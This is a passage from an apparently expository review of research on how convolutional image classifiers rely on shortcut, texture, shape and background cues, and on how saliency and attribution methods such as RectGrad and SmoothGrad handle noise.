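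$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c ,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut feature larger in the input without adding any information about the class.

Even the best possible classifier makes some use of the shortcut feature. If the two features are right 85% and 90% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, as in one of the experiments, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with this optimum. They take 900 evenly spaced combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, record the network's decision $\hat y_i$ (1 or 0) for each, and compute

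$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right),$$

where $n$ is 900. A classifier that uses only the shortcut feature has a reliance of +1, and one that uses only the core feature has −1. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut feature was amplified enough, they relied mainly on it even if it was less predictive. One such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. In a separate experiment, Hermann and colleagues amplified both features equally but passed the core feature through several layers of a random non-linear network before adding it to the input. The trained networks then preferred the shortcut feature, which took less processing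 to extract. This is simplicity bias in an experiment that controls the complexity of each feature.

### Why non-linear networks favour the available feature

Linear networks had little shortcut bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it. Learning speed can't fully explain the difference, because gradient descent also learns an amplified feature faster in a linear network.

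Hermann and colleagues explain the difference with the neural tangent kernel. Training a very wide network is approximately equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts a new input's label from its similarity to the training inputs. The architecture determines how the kernel measures similarity. For a linear network, similarity is the dot product of the two inputs, and for a ReLU network it is a curved function of the angle between them, multiplied by their lengths. Hermann and colleagues prove that a linear network's predictions are equally sensitive to a change in the scale of either feature, however available each one is. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the predictions are more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$. Here $a$ is the feature's amplification, and $\mu$, which increases with predictivity, is the distance of each class average from zero.

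For features that are right 85% and 90% of the time, $\mu$ is 1.04 and 1.28. By this rule, the less predictive feature prevails when it is amplified more than 1.24 times as much as the other. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size, since the two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative. The proof assumes that the features vary little within each class and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Hermann and colleagues conclude that shortcut bias is inevitable in non-linear architectures, but the theorem covers only very wide networks with one hidden layer.

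In experiments with fully connected networks, the bias grew with the number of layers. The networks were trained on the 100-number vectors, with the shortcut feature amplified 64 times and correct 85% of the time. The kernel theorem does not cover additional layers, and because the networks had no convolution, the experiments do not show whether a deeper CNN is more biased than a shallower one.

A separate experiment used a CNN, a ResNet-18, trained on images that contained a circle and a square in random positions. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut feature and the square's colour encoded the core feature. When both features were right 90% of the time, the bias towards the shortcut grew as the circle's area increased to five times that of the square. When the circle was four times larger, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. This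 agrees with Wolff and Wolff and also shows that size can outweigh predictivity. The same effect could explain why networks often rely on the background of a photograph, which usually covers more pixels than the object.

### The texture-bias dispute

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) describe the best-known cue-conflict experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They tested networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using 1,280 images from 16 categories made with style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the textures of another. When an image combined the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, a ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with a probability of 64%. They also showed the images to ten people, who saw each one briefly and then clicked on an icon for one of the categories.

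Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50's answers matched the shape 22.1% of the time and VGG-16's 17.2%. Geirhos and colleagues also tested silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. The networks did much worse on these than people, but that could be because such pictures look unlike anything in the training data.

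CNNs can learn to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for telling the classes apart. The network then chose the shape over the texture 81% of the time. Modified ResNets with receptive fields only 9 pixels wide put the right class among their top five answers for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the repainted ones, even when trained on those. A network can therefore classify ordinary ImageNet pictures fairly well from small patches, without combining them into an outline.

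Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that random cropping, a common training technique, strengthens texture bias. The crops can be as small as 8% of the picture and often cut through the object's outline. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 19.5% of cases, compared with 28.4% when trained on central crops. Larger crops combined with colour distortion, blur and noise raised the figure to 55.2%, and longer training raised it to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet, the network's original task, fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Cropping makes shape less predictive, while the other changes make texture less predictive.

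### The same network with a masked background

Wolff and Wolff suspected that the test images favoured texture, because style transfer spreads the elephant skin over the whole picture, including the background, while the cat's shape takes up only part of it. They repeated the test with a ResNet-50, which classified the images by texture 78.6% of the time. When they replaced everything outside the object with white, the same network did so only 33.7% of the time. This figure rose steadily as they faded the original background back in.

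The next experiment used smaller masked objects. An object's area, which carries its texture, shrinks with the square of its width, while its outline shrinks only in proportion to the width. The network should therefore rely more on shape when objects are smaller, and at half size the texture share fell to 12.3%. The prediction from coloured circles and triangles thus held for a network trained on photographs. At a quarter size the texture share was 10.9%, but fewer than half of all answers matched either cue, so this figure describes a minority of the images.

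The masked images are not a neutral test either, because the white background that removes texture also gives the object a sharp outline. In a similar test, Geirhos and colleagues had pasted textures into plain silhouettes and still found a texture bias. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to the contours inside the object, which style transfer preserves and silhouettes lack. Without an agreed way to measure how much shape and texture an image contains, neither 78.6% nor 33.7% can count as the network's true texture bias.

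In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) identified further problems with the original images and the way researchers score them. People often disagreed about which texture an image showed. Their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also leaves out most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When Kim and colleagues used each network's top answer from all 1,000, ImageNet-trained CNNs on average recognised only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures.

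Their alternative benchmark shows shapes and textures in separate images, with ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture. Texture accounts for 0.49 of a ResNet-50's combined score on this benchmark, compared with 0.77 on the original images. But the shape and texture classes are different objects, such as hourglasses and strawberries, so texture's share also depends on which classes they chose.

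### Removing one cue at a time

A network might follow texture when texture and shape disagree, and still need shape to classify an ordinary photograph. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore suppressed one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a three-by-three grid of patches and shuffling them. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of a beak. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

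Burgert and colleagues used 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any picture. They answered by clicking on category names, because the researchers thought that the silhouette icons in the earlier experiment might have encouraged people to choose by shape. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

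| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
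| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The last two are vision transformers, which compare patches across the whole image instead of sliding filters over it. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to the human results. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so training alone accounts for the difference between 27.6% and 61.8%. Even with modern training, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 lost more than three quarters of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

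Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the patches meet. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from a shuffled picture onto the intact original. With a four-by-four grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy with seams alone and 55% with full shuffling. With an eight-by-eight grid, it kept 54% and 7%. The seams therefore explain only part of the loss, up to half with the finer grid. They also interrupt real contours, so the control does not completely separate the effect of added edges from that of broken contours.

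The features that networks relied on also differed between fields. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five data sets each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Disrupting shape did the most damage for everyday photographs. The medical networks depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none, and the networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. This makes sense because many types of land, such as fields or residential areas, have a typical pattern but no typical outline. Even within ImageNet, where local shape generally matters more than texture, 12% of the classes were exceptions. Classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebras and stone walls.

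### Whether the suppression is equally strong

Comparing shuffling with smoothing raises a similar problem to comparing amounts of shape and texture in one image. If shuffling destroys half of the information about the class and smoothing only a tenth, a network will lose more accuracy from shuffling even if it uses both cues equally. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and computed a ratio $J$, the spread between the classes divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

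$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}} .$$

For example, if blurring reduces the ratio from 4 to 3, the SDI is 0.25. They then compared blur, which suppresses texture, with smooth warping, which distorts shape without creating seams. At equal SDI, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

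Jiang and colleagues changed the ways of altering the pictures as well as the calibration, so the calibration alone does not explain the reversal. Ordinary blur damages edges more than the bilateral filter does. On a scale where an intact picture scores 1, Burgert and colleagues measured shape preservation of 0.66 for blur and 0.80 for the filter. Some of the accuracy lost to blur may therefore be due to lost shape. The index is also questionable because Jiang and colleagues fitted their measure of class separation to the same 800 clean pictures that they then altered, using up to 512 dimensions. With so many dimensions for so few pictures, the classes can look better separated than they are, and an alteration may raise the index without removing much information about the class. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the alterations, networks, pictures and measurements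 they chose.

Some engineers still treat texture bias as an established flaw of CNNs. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Girija, 2026) proposes an architecture that penalises texture features and reports that it lowers the texture bias of a ResNet-50 from 55% to 30% on cue-conflict images. Such scores depend heavily on the test images, so the result is weak evidence about how the network classifies ordinary photographs.

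The experiments agree more than the papers' titles suggest. Training can shift a CNN from texture towards shape without changing the architecture, so a strong texture preference is not built into convolution. Older CNNs with basic training also depend more than people do on small-scale detail, whether that is called texture or local shape. The evidence does not settle whether CNNs rely more on texture or local shape, and the answer may depend on how the two are defined.

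### From coloured circles to photographs

Synthetic experiments can show what causes a preference. Wolff and Wolff could change the size of a circle and nothing else, so they know its size made the difference. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues could calculate how much an optimal classifier would use each feature, so they could distinguish excessive reliance on a shortcut from justified reliance. Neither is possible with ordinary photographs, because nobody knows exactly how predictive an outline is, and changing a texture usually changes some edges too.

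The finding that CNNs have no built-in preference for colour, shape or texture is harder to apply to photographs of birds. The shapes in the synthetic images were triangles, squares and plus signs, which look nearly the same every time. A bird's outline changes when it turns its head, opens its wings or sits behind a branch, while its feathers keep much the same pattern. According to Wolff and Wolff, that variation should make a network favour texture. A CNN could therefore treat shape and texture equally in a controlled experiment and still rely mostly on texture in photographs of birds.

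The synthetic images also leave out most of what makes photographs difficult. Their backgrounds are black and their features do not overlap, so the network has no distractors to cancel. Every feature carries information about the class, so these experiments test which informative features a network prefers, but not whether it ignores irrelevant input.

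## What trained networks do with irrelevant input

A gradient saliency map of a bird photograph usually has bright specks scattered over the surrounding leaves as well as the bird. If leaves are equally common in pictures with and without birds, a network that has learned to ignore them should hardly change its score when they change slightly. The specks therefore look like evidence that trained networks do not filter out noise, though other explanations are possible.

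### Four explanations for noisy saliency maps

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) review three explanations from earlier work and add a fourth. The simplest is that the maps are accurate and the network bases its decision on scattered pixels.

A second explanation is that the gradient is discontinuous. The score of a ReLU network is a linear function of the pixels within each small region of image space, and its derivatives jump wherever a ReLU unit switches on or off. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), two images that look the same to a person and get the same class can have very different gradients. The specks would then depend on accidental details of the pixel values. SmoothGrad is meant to remove this dependence by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of an image. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based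 Explanations* (2025) also attributes the specks to the architecture, particularly ReLU networks, and formally links rapid pixel-to-pixel changes in the gradient to sharp changes in the network's output.

The third explanation is saturation. Suppose the score for "bird" rises with the amount of visible plumage until it reaches a ceiling. At the ceiling its derivative is zero, although removing all the plumage would lower the score a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a feature can change the prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero wherever the function is locally flat. Saturation explains why a map can miss the bird but not why there are specks on the leaves, though the specks look brighter if the map is scaled to its own maximum.

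Kim and colleagues propose instead that irrelevant features pass through the ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes a derivative back only if it is active, so a pixel can have a non-zero derivative only if a chain of active units connects it to the score. On this view, the saliency map is noisy because the network did not drop irrelevant features during the forward pass.

These explanations can all be partly right. For example, leaf features might pass through the ReLU units, while the exact pattern of specks depends on which units are close to switching.

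### A patch without information

To test whether saliency maps can highlight uninformative pixels, Kim and colleagues replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a ten-by-ten patch of random pixel values and trained a CNN on these images. Its test accuracy hardly changed, but its saliency maps were not zero on the patch. Since the patch could not help distinguish the classes, this is evidence against the idea that every highlighted pixel is important to the decision.

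The experiment by Kim and colleagues is weaker evidence that training fails to filter out noise, because it used the same patch for all images. The patch never varied during training, so sensitivity to it never reduced the network's accuracy. The derivative describes what would happen if the patch changed, and the network had no training examples of that. A convolutional filter that detects edges on a bird will also respond to edges in the patch. A new random patch in each image would have been a better test, because the network could then have reduced its training loss by becoming insensitive to the patch.

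In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class. They blanked out middle-layer activations in random order, either on the object or on the background, and measured how far the correct class's score stayed ahead of the next highest. Blanking out the object reduced this lead more, so the object's features mattered more to the decision.

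Finally, Kim and colleagues looked at the feature maps of images with noisy saliency maps. The network seemed to keep background features about as often as object features, although the background mattered less. They concluded that filters keep or drop features regardless of relevance. However, they judged this by eye and left it to future research to measure how often each kind of feature is active.

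### Rectified Gradient

If the network does not drop irrelevant features on the way forward, an attribution method could drop them on the way back. Kim and colleagues propose such a method, called Rectified Gradient or RectGrad. Ordinary backpropagation passes the gradient through every active ReLU unit. RectGrad passes it only through units that contribute enough to the score:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \begin{cases} R_i^{(l+1)} & \text{if } a_i^{(l)} R_i^{(l+1)} > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

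Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $R_i^{(l+1)}$ is the gradient that reaches it from the layers above. The threshold $\tau$ is a percentile of the products $a_i^{(l)} R_i^{(l+1)}$ within each layer, usually the 98th. At the input, the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values and discards negative results.

For example, suppose four units have activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the gradients of the score with respect to them are 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives contributions of 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass, RectGrad selects the second, which raises the score most. Selecting the largest activation would pick the first unit, and selecting the largest gradient would pick the fourth, which contributes nothing.

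On the network trained with the random patch, a variant of RectGrad assigned less attribution to the patch than any other method. Kim and colleagues also replaced the pixels that each method ranked highest with a constant value, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly, giving a low score. RectGrad scored 0.539, multiplying the gradient by the input scored 0.541, and a random ranking scored 0.556. The plain saliency map scored 0.557, no better than random. When they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels instead, RectGrad had a clearer advantage, scoring 0.338 against 0.393 for the next best method and 0.444 for a random ranking. It therefore seems better at finding pixels that can be removed than at finding the most important ones.

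The most serious objection to RectGrad is that its maps do not depend on the whole network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting from the last layer. Maps from RectGrad and several related methods stayed nearly the same when only the later layers were random. Those layers determine which class gets the highest score, so a map that does not depend on them cannot explain why the network chose "bird" over "dog".

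Kim and colleagues had found that RectGrad's maps did change when they altered an image slightly to make the network misclassify it. But such an alteration affects the activations in every layer, so a map can change even if it has little to do with the class it is supposed to explain. The test by Sixt and colleagues is more informative because it does not change the image.

A method that discards 98% of the units in each layer, whether or not they matter, should also be expected to produce a clean map. In maps of a cabbage butterfly, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles left flowers and grass visible, while thresholds above the 95th left mainly the spots on the wings. Whether the background seems to be part of the explanation therefore depends on the threshold the user chooses. Kim and colleagues treat attribution to the background as noise, but Xiao and colleagues found that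 networks can classify many images from the background alone, and a map that omits the background is misleading if the network uses it.

### How noise can survive and still not matter

Noise can be strong in the middle layers and have no effect on the score. Suppose one unit responds to plumage plus leaf brightness, another responds to leaf brightness alone, and the score is the first activation minus the second. If plumage contributes 5 and leaf brightness 3, the activations are 8 and 3, and the score is 5. In stronger light on the leaves, the activations might be 11 and 6, but the score would still be 5. The network cancels the distractor by subtraction, so leaf brightness is visible in the feature maps even though it does not affect the score.

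The ordinary gradient handles this example correctly, because the derivative of the score with respect to leaf brightness is 1 − 1 = 0. RectGrad gives the leaves an attribution of 3, against 5 for the plumage. The second unit, which cancels the noise from the leaves, contributes −3 to the score, so any threshold of zero or more removes it. The gradient then reaches the leaves only through the first unit.

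Random, unstructured noise can average out in the score while the saliency map remains noisy. Suppose a score depends on 100 plumage pixels with weights of 0.05 and on 1,000 leaf pixels with weights of +0.01 or −0.01 in random order. The absolute values of the weights add up to 5 for the plumage and 10 for the leaves, so two thirds of the saliency map's total brightness lies on the leaves. But if each plumage pixel has a brightness of 1, the plumage raises the score by 5. If the leaf pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their combined effect has a standard deviation of only $0.01\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.3.

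Noise can remain in a network's middle layers without affecting its final decision, so "the network does not filter out noise" and "the classifier ignores noise" can both be true of the same network. In the invertible network i-RevNet, all the noise survives until the last step. To find out what an ordinary network does, researchers have to measure what reaches each layer and how much it affects the outcome.

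### What a classifier needs from the image

In *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2018) measured which parts of the input classifiers need. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on about 92 million photographs from Flickr. They then placed it in front of a trained classifier and adjusted the second half of the autoencoder to make the classifier more accurate, keeping the classifier's own weights fixed. The adjusted autoencoder should preserve what helps the classifier and may lose the rest.

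They repeated this for several classifiers and tested each one on images adapted to the others. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images that each of three classifiers got right.

| Images | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.4 | 74.0 | 77.1 |
| Reconstructed, not adapted | 67.6 | 71.2 | 74.4 |
| Adapted to VGG-16 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| Adapted to ResNet-50 | 7.1 | 74.9 | 72.5 |
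| Adapted to Inception v3 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 76.7 |

Images adapted to VGG-16 worked well for all three classifiers, but images adapted to ResNet-50 were almost useless to VGG-16, whose accuracy fell to about a tenth of its usual level. Palacio and colleagues infer that VGG-16 uses more of the input than the other two, and that ResNet-50 may use less than 10% of it. The 10% figure comes from that drop in accuracy, not from counting pixels or measuring information directly.

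Inception v3 still classified 72.5% of those images correctly, so they must have contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects. The autoencoder had also covered them with a faint checkerboard pattern, which may have disrupted VGG-16. The experiment shows that classifiers rely on different things in an image, but not what fraction of the image any of them uses.

Palacio and colleagues also added random noise to the pictures. The classifiers became steadily less accurate as the noise increased, but their accuracy improved when the noisy pictures were first passed through the adapted autoencoders. The unadapted autoencoder lowered accuracy, so the improvement came from adapting it to the classifier. Evidently the classifiers' own layers had left in some harmful noise that could have been removed.

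### Signal and noise from layer to layer

In a master's thesis, *Signal to Noise Dynamics and Feature Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fiorentinos followed signal and noise through nine CNNs that classify brain tumours in MRI scans. The scans came with outlines of the tumours, so Fiorentinos could separate the activations $S$ in the tumour region from the activations $N$ in the background. The thesis defines the signal-to-noise ratio of a layer, in decibels, as

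$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{std}(N)} ,$$

averaged over all images. Fiorentinos also trained a linear probe on each convolutional layer. This is a simple classifier that receives only that layer's activations, and its accuracy indicates how easily the tumour type can be read from them.

On the original scans, the SNR of VGG-16 stayed fairly stable while probe accuracy rose with depth. In ResNet-50, the SNR peaked in the earliest layers and then declined, but probe accuracy still rose. In DenseNet-121, where each layer receives the output of all earlier layers in its block, the SNR fluctuated without a clear trend. Probe accuracy also fluctuated, improving mainly at the transitions between blocks.

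Fiorentinos then added strong Gaussian noise to the scans. In VGG-16, the SNR fell considerably from layer to layer, yet probe accuracy rose to nearly 100% in the last layers. In ResNet-50, probe accuracy recovered only partly and less steadily. In DenseNet-121, it stayed low throughout, apart from small jumps at the transitions. Fiorentinos suggests that DenseNet-121's many connections spread the noise through the network, but the experiment did not test this by removing connections.

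These results show that a falling SNR does not mean a layer is losing information about the class. The network may be combining activations in a way that makes the class easier to read while the background continues to vary, as in the subtraction example. The definition of SNR also counts all variation outside the tumour as noise, but the surrounding tissue shows where in the brain the tumour lies. This may help to identify its type, so some of that variation could be signal. The probes' nearly perfect accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the networks' own performance. VGG-19's probes came close to 100% too, but the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.886 on the test scans. The trends across layers are therefore more informative than the exact accuracies.

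Under a different definition, however, noise falls towards the output. *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning* (2023) defines signal as the combined support that a layer's filters give to the correct class, and noise as the support they give to other classes. In a VGG-16 trained on 100 classes of small photographs, the estimated signal in the fourth layer was about 18, while one component of the noise alone was about 29. In the tenth layer, the average signal was about 27 and the total noise was 1.3. *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning* (2023) also reports that noise fell towards the output in a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10. These findings are compatible with Fiorentinos's results, because evidence for the wrong classes can decrease while the response to the background keeps varying.

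*Benchmarking Inference Performance of Deep Learning Models on Analog Devices* (2020) found that all layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet tolerated weak noise, but stronger noise did more damage in earlier layers than in later ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if each layer of a CNN removed some of the remaining noise, because noise added early would then have the most layers left to remove it.

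Some networks can amplify noise. Labatie (2018) analysed untrained networks with random weights and found that plain stacks of layers either shrink the signal to a point or a line, or become more sensitive to noise with depth. Skip connections avoid both problems when combined with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard mean and spread. Yet in Fiorentinos's experiments, the plain VGG networks handled noise better than ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, so the behaviour of an untrained network does not reliably predict how a trained one handles noisy scans.

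### Confident decisions from a few pixels

A network can also be confident when almost all of the image is missing. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) searched for small sets of pixels that are enough for a confident decision. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least. The 5% of pixels they kept in each CIFAR-10 image, about 51 of 1,024, look like meaningless dots to a person.

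The networks classified these dots about as accurately as full images, and on average with slightly more confidence. Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the dots alone. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on full images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Trained on full images, tested on selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
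| Trained on full images, tested on random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Trained and tested on selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Trained and tested on random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

Four people who tried to classify 100 such images averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Human accuracy on full CIFAR-10 images is about 94%. Carter and colleagues call the networks' behaviour overinterpretation, which means finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image where a person would see nothing relevant. They conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, because new networks trained on them could classify new images.

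That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because the first network's prediction determined which pixels to keep. In an extreme case, a procedure might keep pixels on the left whenever the first network predicted "bird" and pixels on the right whenever it predicted "dog". A second network could then classify the images from the positions of the pixels, whatever their colours. The selection may therefore have added information about the class that the pixels themselves did not contain. Random selection doesn't have this problem. An accuracy of about 50% from 51 random pixels shows that even a few scattered colours carry a lot of information in CIFAR-10, perhaps because a blue sky suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

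The selected pixels also partly reflected quirks of the network used to choose them. Pixels chosen with one ResNet-18 gave that network an accuracy of 94.8%, but a second ResNet-18 that differed only in its random starting weights got 25.8% on them. The search also selected pixels that are sufficient when everything else is masked, and these are not necessarily the ones that determine the network's decision on the full image.

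On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed on average 9.1% of the pixels to be at least 90% confident. Many of these pixels lay near the edge of the picture or outside the object. For a pizza they were concentrated on the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. A network trained on 10% of the pixels of each ImageNet picture reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the original network on full pictures. Here too, the pixel selection may have leaked information.

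Carter and colleagues tested two remedies. The first averages the scores of several separately trained networks. Because different networks respond to different sets of pixels, the average reaches high confidence only when more of the image is visible, and it is also more accurate. The second, input dropout, sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero in both training and testing. For ResNet-18, this lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with blur, noise and other damage. Both remedies increased the number of pixels the classifier needed for a confident prediction. Needing more pixels does not necessarily mean that a classifier relies on better evidence, but people also recognised the images more often when more pixels were visible.

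The selected pixels resemble what Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust features in 2019, which predict the class but are easily disturbed. These features are signal, even if they look like noise to a person. As Fiorentinos recounts, Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to them. An adversarial example is an image with a change too small for people to notice that makes a network confidently wrong. Adversarial training, which trains a network on such images, did not prevent overinterpretation in the network that Carter and colleagues examined. They again found small, meaningless sets of pixels that were enough for a confident decision.

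Carter and colleagues also cite a cancer classifier that based its decisions on whether the photograph contained a ruler. Dermatologists had placed rulers next to marks they already suspected were cancerous. A search for sufficient pixels could expose this shortcut, since the network would remain confident when only the ruler was visible. A doctor would recognise this problem at once, but could not tell what was wrong from 51 scattered dots.

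### Noise on the object and noise behind it

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, tested networks by adding noise instead of removing pixels. They collected about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes and had workers outline the objects. Then they added Gaussian noise at seven strengths, either to the object or to everything around it. The networks had frozen weights except for a new final layer, and all classified more than 90% of the clean pictures correctly.

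Let $a_{fg}$ be a network's accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ its accuracy with noise in the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)} .$$

If accuracy is 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise in the background, the average is 70% and the RFS is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, so networks can be compared even if they differ in their general resistance to noise. RFS ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object reduces accuracy more than noise in the background.

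On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than in the background, but the reverse was true in many individual pictures, especially those of ships and birds. When Moayeri and colleagues looked for pictures in which the networks focused on the background, they found water and coasts behind ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders around birds. Such backgrounds can help identify the object, so they are not necessarily noise.

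Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of all, much lower than that of ordinary ResNets. Networks trained with SimCLR, which uses no labels and teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same picture, had the next lowest. Vision transformers became relatively less sensitive to the background as the noise got stronger, while the RFS of ResNets hardly changed.

The result for adversarial training is surprising because this training produces much cleaner saliency maps, as Kim and colleagues note. A network can evidently produce cleaner maps without being less affected by the background.

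However, a network can have a low RFS either because it uses the background as evidence or because background noise disturbs its response to the object, even if it uses only the object as evidence. Moayeri and colleagues also replaced the background with plain grey to remove it without adding random noise. Adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR again lost the most accuracy, which suggests that they do rely more on the background. But some of the loss may come from how unusual pictures with a grey background look.

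Moayeri and colleagues then compared these measurements with maps from Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using the activations and gradients of a late layer. On average, the maps overlapped with the objects about equally in all the networks, although background noise affected some networks much more than others.

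## How attribution methods assign a decision to pixels, and why noise misleads them

The basic saliency map shows how the class score would respond to a small change in each pixel. But someone who asks why a network classified a picture as a bird usually wants to know how much each part of the picture contributed to the score. A contribution is defined only relative to an alternative, such as the same picture with that part blacked out. The main attribution methods use different alternatives, so they measure different things about the same decision.

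### Gradient times input and SmoothGrad

The simplest estimate of a pixel's contribution is its value multiplied by its derivative,

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ and $S$ is the class score. In a linear model the derivative is the pixel's weight, so $\phi_i$ is exactly what the pixel adds to the score compared with a value of zero. Zero is therefore the method's built-in reference, and a pixel with that value always gets an attribution of zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that if zero stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognises the ball. These maps look sharper than plain saliency maps, but some of the sharpness may come from the picture itself. An edge in the picture can produce an edge in the product even where the derivatives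 have none.

SmoothGrad is meant to remove the specks that come from rapid fluctuations in the gradient, which Smilkov and colleagues observed between two versions of a photograph that looked the same to a person. It averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

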